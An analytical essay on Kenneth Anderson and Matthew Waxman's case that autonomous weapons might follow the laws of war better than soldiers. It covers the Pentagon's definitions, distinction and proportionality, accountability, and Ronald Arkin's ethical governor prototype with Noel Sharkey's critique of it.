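# Kenneth Anderson's argument that autonomous weapons might follow the laws of war better than human soldiers

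## Background on the laws of war, autonomous weapons and Kenneth Anderson

Kenneth Anderson is a law professor at American University in Washington. He writes on the laws of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, which are the international rules on how war may be fought. Since 2012 he has argued, mostly together with Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School, that weapons that select and attack targets on their own might in some settings spare civilians better than human soldiers do, and that a treaty banning them now could lose that benefit. Roboticists, philosophers and human rights groups have disputed nearly every part of this argument. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what the law already requires of any weapon.

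### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Anderson takes his definition of an autonomous weapon from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), dated 21 November 2012. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Here, "engage" means attack.

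The test is therefore whether the weapon or a person picks the target. A missile that steers itself toward a tank the pilot has chosen is only semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. Software that finds or recommends targets while a human decides whether to attack is decision support, which also falls outside the definition. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence or any particular level of sophistication. Landmines are therefore an odd case, because nobody aims them once they are in the ground. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) concede that a mine might qualify if "select" means no more than "triggered". They set mines aside and discuss only weapons designed to choose among possible targets. The Pentagon's directive also excludes mines, along with cyber weapons, according to the copy kept by AGORA,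 an online archive of AI policy documents.

Weapons that meet the definition have existed for decades. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, has defended US warships against incoming missiles since 1980 without a sailor having to select each one. Patriot, a land-based missile battery, can work in a similar way against missiles. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson and Waxman named both as autonomous systems already in use. People switch these systems on, watch them and can override them, and the targets are other machines. Naval versions usually operate where there are few civilians. Navies automated them because a crew has too little time to decide about each missile when several fast ones arrive together. Aegis, a US naval air-defense system, has four levels of human control. In the last, "casualty" mode, it acts without human intervention, according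 to a footnote in Anderson and Waxman's *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012).

Anderson and Waxman also use "autonomy" in a narrower, engineering sense. A machine that carries out pre-programmed actions in a well-defined environment is merely automated. They reserve "genuine" autonomy for robots that can generate actions to adapt to changing and unpredictable surroundings. Phalanx is autonomous by the Pentagon's test but seems merely automated in this narrower sense. So they can predict that genuine autonomy will stay rare for the foreseeable future even though weapons that are autonomous in the Pentagon's sense have been on warships for decades.

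Anderson and his colleagues imagine a series of robots that protect peacekeepers from snipers in a city. The simplest detects the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. A more advanced robot starts the attack itself, and the soldier can only veto it. A still later one fires on its own and asks for permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons excludes the first robot but includes the second, which it calls "operator-supervised", because a weapon can be autonomous even if a human can veto its attacks. As for the third robot, Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no weapon could yet assess civilian status or estimate harm as part of its own targeting decisions, and that research on this was still theoretical. Their prediction that machines might one day follow the laws of war better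 than soldiers was therefore about weapons that did not yet exist.

### The directive since 2012

The Defense Department amended the directive in May 2017 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has 24 pages, up from 15. The trade news site Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it added ethical principles for new weapons programs, a flowchart of the decisions officials have to work through, and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wanted such limits, complained that the policy still did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, an active user of armed drones. It also found the old definition intact. The new definition says "an operator" instead of "a human operator", with no evident change of meaning.

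Neither version requires a human to approve each attack, though officials and commentators often assume that one does. Horowitz (2025), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, called this requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

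The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 to speed up the military use of AI, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit human judgment over the use of force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

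A revision could usefully fix the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for tanks one by one, it is hard to say that the operator selected what they hit. Orders also blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself, yet its operator reportedly makes the final decision on each attack. The Pentagon's label for a weapon is therefore a poor guide to how well it recognizes anything, and Anderson's argument depends on recognition.

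### The rules an attack has to satisfy

Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck-mounted rocket launcher parked in a village street, between a bakery and a block of flats. The army has an armed drone that can search the village, recognize launchers and attack them without human approval.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and never to aim at civilians. Determining whether a truck carries rockets or drainpipes is a problem of recognizing shapes, which a machine with good sensors might do well. It is harder to classify a man standing beside the truck, who may be loading rockets or walking home. If he wears no uniform, the difference lies in what he is doing and why. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that codifies most of these rules, requires attackers to presume that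 a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a correctly identified target, if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Destroying a launcher brings a much greater advantage if it is about to fire on a town than if it has run out of rockets. The attacker must weigh that advantage against the expected harm to the people in the flats and the queue outside the bakery, and the Protocol gives no formula for doing so. Lawyers judge the attacker by what a reasonable commander could have expected beforehand, not by the number of people killed. To comply, the army needs an estimate of who is nearby and a judgment of how much this launcher matters to the battle at this moment, which no camera over the village can supply. A commander can make that judgment before launching the drone, but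 it becomes more out of date the longer the drone searches.

Lawyers should have examined the drone long before it reached the village. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers would want to know how often this drone mistakes ordinary trucks for launchers, and whether it does so more often in rain or among buildings. They might approve it for open desert but not for villages. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so outsiders can seldom check how strict a review was. The United States never ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons anyway, as a matter of policy. Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to insist that every state carry out such reviews, with special scrutiny for weapons that choose their own targets,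 and to be less secretive about the reviews it conducts itself.

The words "some or all" matter a great deal to the argument about a ban, because a weapon is unlawful in itself if there is no lawful way to use it. Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The standard example is a contagious disease, which spreads from soldiers to everyone else wherever an army releases it. A rifle is a lawful weapon, even though a soldier who fires it into a crowded market uses it unlawfully. Likewise, if the launcher-hunting drone works in the desert, the drone itself is lawful, though sending it into the village may be a crime.

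Anderson and colleagues rely heavily on this distinction. Artillery and long-range missiles can also malfunction, and armies can misuse them, yet nobody calls them "inherently illegal"; for them, "the question is one of lawful use". That seems right under existing law, at least for any autonomous weapon that performs reliably in some setting. The distinction is harder to apply in practice. Anderson and Waxman imagine a weapon that Russia or China might build and sell, which shoots at anyone who is firing and is probably hostile, and which may have no ability to take account of nearby civilians. They place it in a city full of civilians and say the American government would not consider it a legal weapon. But that verdict depends largely on the setting, because the defect they describe is a failure of proportionality, and the same machine might break no rule on an empty frontier.

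### Anderson, his texts and his opponents

Anderson teaches at American University's Washington College of Law and specializes in the law of war and national security. When he began to write about robots, he also belonged to a task force on national security and law at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, and was a non-resident fellow at the Brookings Institution. He had already written about targeted killing with remotely piloted drones, where he responded to the objection that weapons which put no soldier at risk make it too easy to resort to force. He is not an engineer and relies on engineers to judge what robots can do or will be able to do.

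Anderson's first text on the subject is *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, written with Waxman for the magazine *Policy Review*. The draft, dated 5 April 2012, calls prohibitory treaties unworkable and ethically questionable. Human Rights Watch proposed such a treaty seven months later, so his position did not begin as a reply to the campaign for a ban. The Hoover paper, also written with Waxman, followed in April 2013. It adopts the Pentagon's new definition and opposes the campaign in its subtitle, *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*. That November, they made the case to a general audience in the *Wall Street Journal*.

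The 2014 article, which has Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, as its third author, appeared in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. In 2016 Anderson published a paper in a Temple University law journal asking why states were in such a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons but not cyber weapons. The last of the main texts is a chapter with Waxman in the 2017 *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology*. Of the five longer pieces, only the Temple paper is Anderson's alone, so the argument known as his is for most purposes Anderson and Waxman's.

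The wider public first heard about the subject from opponents of autonomous weapons. On 19 November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its directive, Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The two groups argued that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet the demands of distinction and proportionality. They added that machines lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and that it would be unclear whom to hold responsible for an unlawful killing. They asked states to ban the development, production and use of such weapons by treaty before armies had them. A coalition of organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following April. By May 2014, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds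 of arms, were discussing the matter extensively. Anderson and colleagues responded to the point about compassion by arguing that much of the law of war exists to contain what soldiers do out of fear, anger and vengeance.

The engineering work that supports Anderson's argument comes largely from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that checks a proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks it if it breaks one. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, doubts that anyone can program a machine to meet the legal standard. Anderson and Waxman thanked both men for their help in the 2012 draft. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, holds that it is wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine. Better sensors and software could in principle answer Sharkey's objection,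 but not Asaro's.

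## Anderson's case for machine compliance and against a ban

Anderson compares future machines with soldiers as they are, not with soldiers who follow the law perfectly. He and Waxman never set the argument out formally, but across their texts it runs like this:

1. Soldiers sometimes attack people they should not attack. Fear, panic and the wish for revenge cause some of these attacks, and the limits of human senses and reasoning cause others.
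2. A machine feels no fear or anger and has no need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching man is armed may die for it, whereas an army can afford to lose a robot.
3. In some settings, therefore, machines might misidentify fewer targets, estimate the harm to bystanders more accurately, or use less force than soldiers would.
4. The law of war exists to protect civilians and limit suffering. Virtue in soldiers is a means to that end, so a machine that serves the end better is an improvement even though it has no virtue.
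5. States ought to look for these gains.
6. A ban would give them up, and a ban that reached research would also keep anyone from finding out what they were.

The weakest step in Anderson's argument is the inference that calm machines will be accurate. Lacking fear does not help a machine recognize anything, so a robot could still mistake a shovel for a rifle. Anderson also needs a premise about what engineers can build, and for that he relies on others, chiefly Arkin.

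Comparing autonomous weapons with frightened soldiers also overstates the machines' advantage. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone sits far from the fighting and has no need to shoot first. Anderson and colleagues note that autonomous weapons share this advantage with remotely piloted ones. The alternative to an autonomous drone is often a remote pilot, who may be tired or angry but is in no danger.

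Autonomy could make strikes faster. Anderson and colleagues argue that speed can protect civilians, because people have less time to wander into the target area between when an army identifies a target and when it strikes. Their example is Libya in 2011. NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit vehicles moving among civilians in towns, so NATO asked the United States for armed drones. But people flew those drones and decided when to fire, so the episode is good evidence for aircraft that can loiter but provides little evidence about machines that pick their own targets.

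### How much Anderson actually claims

Anderson and Waxman think it "quite possible" that fully autonomous weapons will never meet the legal standard, but they reject the claim that this is certain. Research on machine decision-making was only a couple of decades old when they wrote in 2013, and they saw no basis for sweeping conclusions about its limits. They also admit a danger in their own position, since faith in technology may tempt armies to neglect the human weaknesses that lead to unlawful killing.

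They expect the early weapons to fight other machines, or to operate where there are few civilians, as in an attack on a submarine. Later texts add air combat over the open ocean and tank battles in uninhabited deserts. They say it is a mistake to start with infantry combat in cities, where a lawful autonomous weapon would be hardest to design, if anyone could design one at all.

Proportionality is the most difficult rule to program. The software would have to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, subtract one from the other, and compare the result with some standard of "excessive". Somebody would first have to assign values to targets, buildings and categories of people. Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2013 that engineers were a long way from managing this in places full of civilians. They suggest avoiding the problem with a fixed rule that the weapon may not fire, or may not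 fire without an operator's approval, if it identifies any human within a set radius of the target. Because this rule is stricter than the law, which permits some civilian deaths, the weapon would not have to weigh harm against advantage.

The drone searching for a rocket launcher in the village would hold its fire as soon as it detected the queue outside the bakery. But its sensors might miss the people inside the flats, and the rule would then fail to protect them. An enemy who worked out the rule could also protect every launcher by parking it near a crowd.

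A bigger limitation is that a weapon that cannot fire near any human being is useful only against objects. It could not guard a checkpoint or search houses, where fear and revenge are most likely to lead to wrongful killings. Even a perfect record for such weapons would therefore be little evidence that machines can outdo soldiers in that kind of work. Anderson and Waxman's later chapter for the Oxford handbook, *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), describes a looser setting, under which the weapon holds its fire if it detects any civilian. That would let it attack enemy soldiers, but only if it could tell them from civilians, and whether machines can do so is in dispute.

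Weapons without such a simple rule need a confidence threshold. Recognition software typically gives a probability that a truck is a launcher, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the weapon fires. Anderson and Waxman point out that human judgments are matters of probability too. They expect the right threshold to vary with the place and the mission. Engineers, lawyers and commanders would have to argue about where to set it, much as armies already do when they write rules of engagement.

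No single threshold suits every place, as some invented figures show. Suppose that, at a given threshold, the drone attacks 95% of the launchers it sees and 1% of the ordinary trucks. In a desert convoy of 50 launchers and 50 trucks, it would hit 47 or 48 launchers and probably no more than one truck. In a region with 5 launchers and 1,000 trucks, it would hit nearly all the launchers and about ten trucks, so roughly two in three attacks would be wrong. A reviewer who knew only the desert results would badly misjudge how the same software would perform elsewhere.

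A state that doesn't care about the law can skip all this work. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy", Anderson and Waxman write, while a lawful autonomous weapon for the most difficult settings is hard to build. They treat this as a reason for the United States and its allies to press for common standards. It also complicates the comparison with soldiers, because if carelessly designed weapons are quicker and cheaper to build, they may arrive first and in greater numbers. The average autonomous weapon could then be worse than the average soldier even if the best ones were better. Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, answers this in part by arguing that an army indifferent to civilians can already do as much damage with ordinary bombardment. That may be right about the worst armies, but it is less reassuring about armies that mean to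 obey the law and buy a weapon that is not good enough.

### How the claim changed between 2012 and 2017

In their April 2012 draft, Anderson and Waxman referred to "the humanitarian advantages created by the precision of some systems". A year later, they changed this to advantages "that may be created". They also became more cautious in other passages, writing that machines "might" reduce harm to civilians instead of "would, if successful", and adding the aside "assuming there are any such gains". But they criticized a ban more strongly, calling it "normatively dubious, indeed wrong" where they had earlier called it "ethically questionable".

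So Anderson and Waxman became less sure of the benefit and more sure that prohibiting the weapons was wrong. These changes are compatible because Human Rights Watch had meanwhile proposed a ban that covered development, and forbidding people to study a technology seems stranger the less anyone knows about it. The 2013 paper also contains the hard rules, the confidence thresholds and the point about human virtue, none of which is in the 2012 draft. In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, an October 2013 essay in The New Republic, Anderson and Waxman admitted that nobody could say how much automation would reduce the harms of war. But they now treated pursuing the possible benefit as a duty, calling it "morally wrong" not to look for whatever gains there were.

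The 2014 article with Reisner addresses a problem the earlier texts had barely touched, which is that people may be unable to predict what a learning machine will decide or to explain its decisions afterwards. Anderson and colleagues reply that soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they don't understand, and that they only need to know what it can do and where it fails. This reply is fair for a missile defense gun with a narrow job but weaker for software that has learned to recognize people, because its makers may not know where it fails until it is used in conditions nobody tested.

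The same article is more open to international rules than the earlier articles. It says that some international instrument is "probably needed eventually", but not a ban or a moratorium. The instrument might, for example, require an override switch or sensors of a minimum quality. The article also gives the plainest statement of the principle behind the whole argument: rules should be neutral between human and machine, and what matters is how well the "who" or the "what" on the battlefield obeys the law.

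Writing alone in 2016, Anderson calls a total ban a "moral mistake" and says there is an "affirmative moral obligation" to extract whatever "net benefits" the technology allows. Counting net benefits means subtracting the harms, and he names one, that people may trust these systems to do more than they can. He also lists the reasons for building autonomous weapons: speed, keeping one's own soldiers out of danger, and precision. He reports that only the need for speed had so far led anyone to build them, to stop missiles and rockets, which means that the hope of sparing civilians had not yet produced any.

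By 2017 Anderson and Waxman were calling the claim a "testable hypothesis", a phrase they borrowed from Arkin. Engineers would prove or disprove it by trying to build machines that comply with the law. This position is more careful than the one they took in 2012, but it is not clear what would disprove the claim. If a weapon fails in a city, its defenders can say that a later one may succeed, or that this one is still fit for the desert. A real test would require them to specify the setting, the soldiers for comparison and the errors that count, and they specify none of these in the chapter. They also accept that something may be lost morally when a machine decides to kill, but they hold that human dignity must at some point give way if the machine clearly kills fewer people.

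### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian, but when an autonomous weapon kills one, the court has to look for somebody else to try, and each candidate has a plausible defense. Anderson and Waxman acknowledge these defenses in their 2017 chapter. Nobody can expect the soldier in the field to understand the program. The planners could not know exactly how the weapon would behave in combat. The engineers normally answer to the law on defective products, which has little in common with the law on war crimes.

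The British defense ministry proposed in 2011 that responsibility should stay with the last person to authorize the activity. In a footnote to the 2012 draft, Anderson and Waxman doubt that this will work. Either courts will excuse anyone who reasonably relied on the design, or they will hold that last person liable regardless of fault. Anderson and Waxman wonder whether anyone would apply so strict a rule.

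Anderson answers the objection without claiming that there will always be a culprit. He thinks critics put too much faith in criminal trials, which are only one way to enforce the law of war. In his view, the law protects people best when it binds a whole side. It shapes how a state or armed group plans its operations, what rules of engagement it gives its troops and which weapons it approves, and other states can penalize a side that breaks it. Insisting on an individual defendant, he argues, might block weapons that would reduce the killing. In 2016 he added that militaries already divide responsibility among many people. A sailor who fires a missile at a point hundreds of miles away depends on specialists whom the sailor will often never meet, and any of them may have made a mistake.

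Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, quotes the reply in its 2012 form and rejects it. He writes that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability "is not a moral option", and that many more civilians could be in danger if there is no accountability to enforce compliance. The second point applies Anderson's own standard, harm to civilians. If the fear of prosecution makes commanders careful about where they send a weapon, removing that fear could lead to more civilian deaths than better sensors prevent.

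Neither man offers evidence of how much prosecutions deter. Anderson seems right that the gap is narrower than it looks. A prosecutor could still charge a commander who knowingly sent a weapon into a town where it was bound to kill indiscriminately, and human soldiers who kill civilians by honest mistake generally commit no war crime. But his alternative depends heavily on reviews that states carry out on their own weapons and rarely publish. Unless states accept the openness he recommends, the public would have to trust the governments whose conduct is in question.

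### Whether safer weapons mean more war

Another objection is that political leaders may resort to force more readily if the weapons keep their own country's soldiers out of danger and kill fewer civilians per attack.

Anderson and Waxman call this objection "morally and practically misconceived". They say that withholding a protection from civilians and soldiers because leaders might otherwise fight too often holds those people hostage, as "mere means to pressure political leaders". They add that the same objection would apply to remotely piloted drones, high-altitude bombing and anything else that makes war less dangerous. Force is sometimes necessary, for instance to stop atrocities, and the amount of war depends far more on politics, diplomacy and the threats states face than on any one kind of weapon.

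The charge of hostage-taking is strong against somebody who wants war to stay horrible so that leaders will avoid it. It is much weaker against somebody who simply counts the victims. Take these invented figures:

| | Attacks | Share wrongful | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Autonomous weapons | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

Each attack by a machine is less than half as likely to be wrongful, but there are ten more wrongful attacks in total. At these error rates, the machines do better overall only if they carry out fewer than 2,500 attacks. A critic who points this out wants to spare the people whom the additional attacks would hit, and is not using anyone as a means to put pressure on leaders.

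Anderson also cannot easily dismiss the total number of deaths, because he holds that weapons should be judged by their effects. He sets dignity aside when a machine would kill fewer people, so it would be odd for him to ignore the total when machines might increase it.

The figures do not show that attacks would triple, or increase at all. They also leave out any lives that the additional attacks might save and the civilians who die in lawful attacks. Anderson's best reply is therefore the factual claim that weapons have little influence on how often states fight, which he and Waxman assert without evidence. This claim also covers only part of the problem, because an army can launch more attacks within a war it would have fought anyway.

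### The gains that a ban would forfeit

Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2013 that if states prohibit research as well as weapons, "future generations will not even be aware" of the benefits they gave up, and that supporters of prohibition must take responsibility for that risk. The warning is reasonable, because when a new weapon kills the wrong people, the deaths are visible and may lead to an inquiry, whereas nobody can identify the people a better weapon would have saved. But if a ban prevents a massacre by a badly designed weapon, nobody can identify those survivors either, so opponents of a ban must also take responsibility for the risk of their position.

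Whether a possible benefit is reason enough to reject a ban depends largely on whether armies would abandon a weapon that turned out badly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that research has a 20% chance of producing a weapon that saves 1,000 lives compared with soldiers. A ban would then give up an average of 200 saved lives. If armies would drop the project whenever the results were poor, the other 80% of cases would cost only money, and the research would be well worth doing. But if they would use the inferior weapon anyway, and it would lead to 300 more deaths than using soldiers, the average loss would be 240 lives. That is more than the 200 saved, so a ban would be better.

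Anderson and Waxman themselves warn that once engineers have fixed a design and a government has spent heavily on it, legal review may become a search for justifications. Their remedy is to involve lawyers from the start. That is sensible, but the case for research depends on how well it works.

They may also exaggerate how much a ban would limit what people could learn about the technology. By their own account, much of it comes from civilian industry, which would go on improving sensors and recognition software under any weapons treaty. Armies could also record which targets decision-support software recommended, let humans make every decision, and later check whether the software or the humans had been right more often.

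The argument applies in full to the ban Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012, because that ban included development. It is much weaker against a ban on use alone. States could still build prototypes, test them against dummies and in simulations, and publish the results. If the machines proved better than soldiers, the parties could amend the treaty. Anderson and Waxman partly acknowledge this when they write that the benefits disappear "particularly" if research is prohibited too.

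Even then, a ban would have drawbacks. Governments seldom pay to perfect a weapon they may not use, and tests cannot fully reproduce the conditions of war. Amending a treaty can take years, during which soldiers would go on making mistakes that machines might have avoided. A treaty that expired unless its parties renewed it would reduce these drawbacks, because supporters of the ban would have to defend it again in light of the test results.

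## Ronald Arkin's design and Noel Sharkey's criticism

Anderson and Waxman cite Ronald Arkin's 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, in both their 2012 draft and their 2013 paper as evidence that a machine might one day apply the laws of war. In the 2012 draft, as Sharkey quotes it, they rank Arkin's work among "the most ambitious" efforts to program distinction and proportionality. Arkin was more modest, describing the report's steps toward an ethical robot as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in its summary, which Schneier (2008) reproduces in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, a post on his security blog. The report presented a design, and by 2009 Arkin's team had turned parts of it into prototype software and run them in simulation, with funding from the US Army Research Office.

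### How the robot clears a shot

Arkin starts with a robot whose program already chooses its actions, including when to fire. Between that program and the weapon, he adds a component he calls the ethical governor, which can stop any shot. The name comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

The governor applies two sets of coded rules, which Arkin calls constraints. Forbidding constraints prohibit certain attacks and come mostly from the laws of war. Obligating constraints specify what the robot must attack on a particular mission and come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when to use force. Each constraint is a logical formula. For example, the rule on cultural property forbids an attack if the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

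Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the checks in order:

1. A human has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military purpose.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No forbidding constraint applies. A single one stops the attack.
4. At least one obligating constraint applies. If none does, the robot holds its fire.
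5. A "collateral damage estimator" compares the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions, and looks for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If it finds nothing acceptable, the robot holds its fire.

The fourth check makes the design stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody has ordered. At the fifth, the software needs to know how much civilian harm is acceptable. The prototype graded each target's military importance from 1 to 5 and looked up the answer:

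| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team made these limits up for the demonstration.

A second component, the "ethical adaptor", works after an attack. It compares the harm to civilians, civilian buildings and friendly troops with the forecast. If the harm was significantly greater, it adds points to a variable named "guilt", which cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes. As the total rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them:

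If V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_l-ethical = ∅

Here V_guilt is the current total, Max_guilt is the limit, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions the robot may take. When the total exceeds the limit, that set is empty, but the robot can continue scouting.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a responsibility advisor that the operator uses before the mission starts. The operator must read every obligating constraint and accept each one by ticking a box, confirm training in the forbidding constraints, and consider what ethicists concluded about similar past missions. A human may override the governor, but only by explicitly taking responsibility. These steps leave a clear record of who accepted what. They help less with errors that nobody could have foreseen, since ticking a box does not make a failure in the recognition software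 more predictable. For the ethical components, Arkin and his colleagues avoided machine learning that people cannot inspect.

### What the tests simulated

In one published test, a simulated drone patrols with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside marked "kill zones". It finds a group attending a funeral, and the control program proposes an attack. The governor receives confirmation that the robot has identified the target, that the target is inside the zone, and that it is near a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark. The rule on cultural property applies, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander. Arkin's team based the scenario loosely on a real event.

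The simulation supplied the identity of the mourners and a map with the cemetery on it, so the drone did not have to recognize a soldier or a cemetery through a camera. The test shows that a logic program can apply a rule correctly once it has the facts, which few people would have doubted. The rule also protects the cemetery rather than the people in it. If the group had met in an open field, this rule would not have protected any civilians among them.

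In another scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The software searched for a place to release a 500-pound bomb and found one that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. This time the program had to make a calculation, but it again used figures that people had typed in. For example, they had rated the bomb 90% effective against a small convoy, a Hellfire missile 20% and a chain gun 2%.

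The guilt variable had its own test. An uncrewed helicopter bombs a target after forecasting no civilian harm. Ground troops then report two civilian deaths, and the robot detects damage to a nearby building. The adaptor calculates:

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Inside the brackets, the first term is for friendly casualties (none), and the second is for the two civilian deaths. The third is for civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance allowed, and the fourth is for excessive damage to buildings. Zero times infinity is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, but the program evidently counts it as zero. The factor of 0.75 is for a mission of medium importance. The limit in this test was 100, but 57.75 was enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter then used Hellfire missiles on a second target, more civilians died, and the adaptor disabled all the weapons.

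The two deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. The rest comes from harm beyond what the robot had forecast and what the target's importance allowed. If the robot had predicted both deaths and rated them acceptable, the total would hardly have risen. A single friendly casualty would have disabled every weapon at once. On a mission of high importance, the factor falls to 0.5 and the same bombing adds 38.5 points. Arkin and colleagues call these numbers arbitrary placeholders and the test a proof of concept, which is fair for a prototype. But somebody would have to choose the numbers for a real weapon, and most of the system's moral judgment would lie in that choice.

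### The soldiers in the comparison

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office ran in Iraq in 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants. Well over a third said torture should be allowed, whether to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, also lists these answers:

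| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels, which fits Anderson's claim that anger leads soldiers to break the rules.

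The survey is weaker support for autonomous weapons than it first appears, because it counted needlessly hitting or kicking someone or damaging property as "mistreatment", but not shooting the wrong person. Armed drones would not prevent such mistreatment during house searches, because they would not replace the soldiers who carry them out. The answers are also self-reports from one country's forces in one war. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that a defense official said troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had. The survey gives good reason to think that soldiers often fall short, but it does not provide a rate of unlawful attacks that engineers could use as a benchmark for a machine.

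Arkin has reasons for optimism besides robots' lack of anger. Future robots could carry better sensors and combine information faster than people can. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore whatever contradicts their expectations. Arkin thinks this tendency contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers might also report their crimes, and its presence might deter some, though a camera that records accurately could provide this benefit without an autonomous weapon.

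In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls his prototype "baby-steps" and says that robots could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily". He has in mind robots that assist soldiers with narrow tasks in wars between states, and he rules out near-term use in counterinsurgency, the kind of war in which the survey took place.

Arkin, the engineer on whom Anderson's argument relies, also disagrees with him on policy. Arkin backed the moratorium that a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, called for in 2013, whereas Anderson and colleagues rejected both a moratorium and a ban. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, still wanted a moratorium until the weapons "can be shown to be safe and effective", and wrote that states should ban them if they turn out not to reduce collateral damage. However, he doubts that anyone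 could enforce a ban, and he objects to imposing one before the research is done.

### Sharkey's criticism

Sharkey thinks Anderson and Waxman misread Arkin's work. He writes that Arkin discusses distinction and proportionality but does no research on either, and only suggests that machines will be able to apply them one day. The governor is a "back-end system" that relies on information from other systems that nobody has built yet. On its own, it cannot distinguish "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank.

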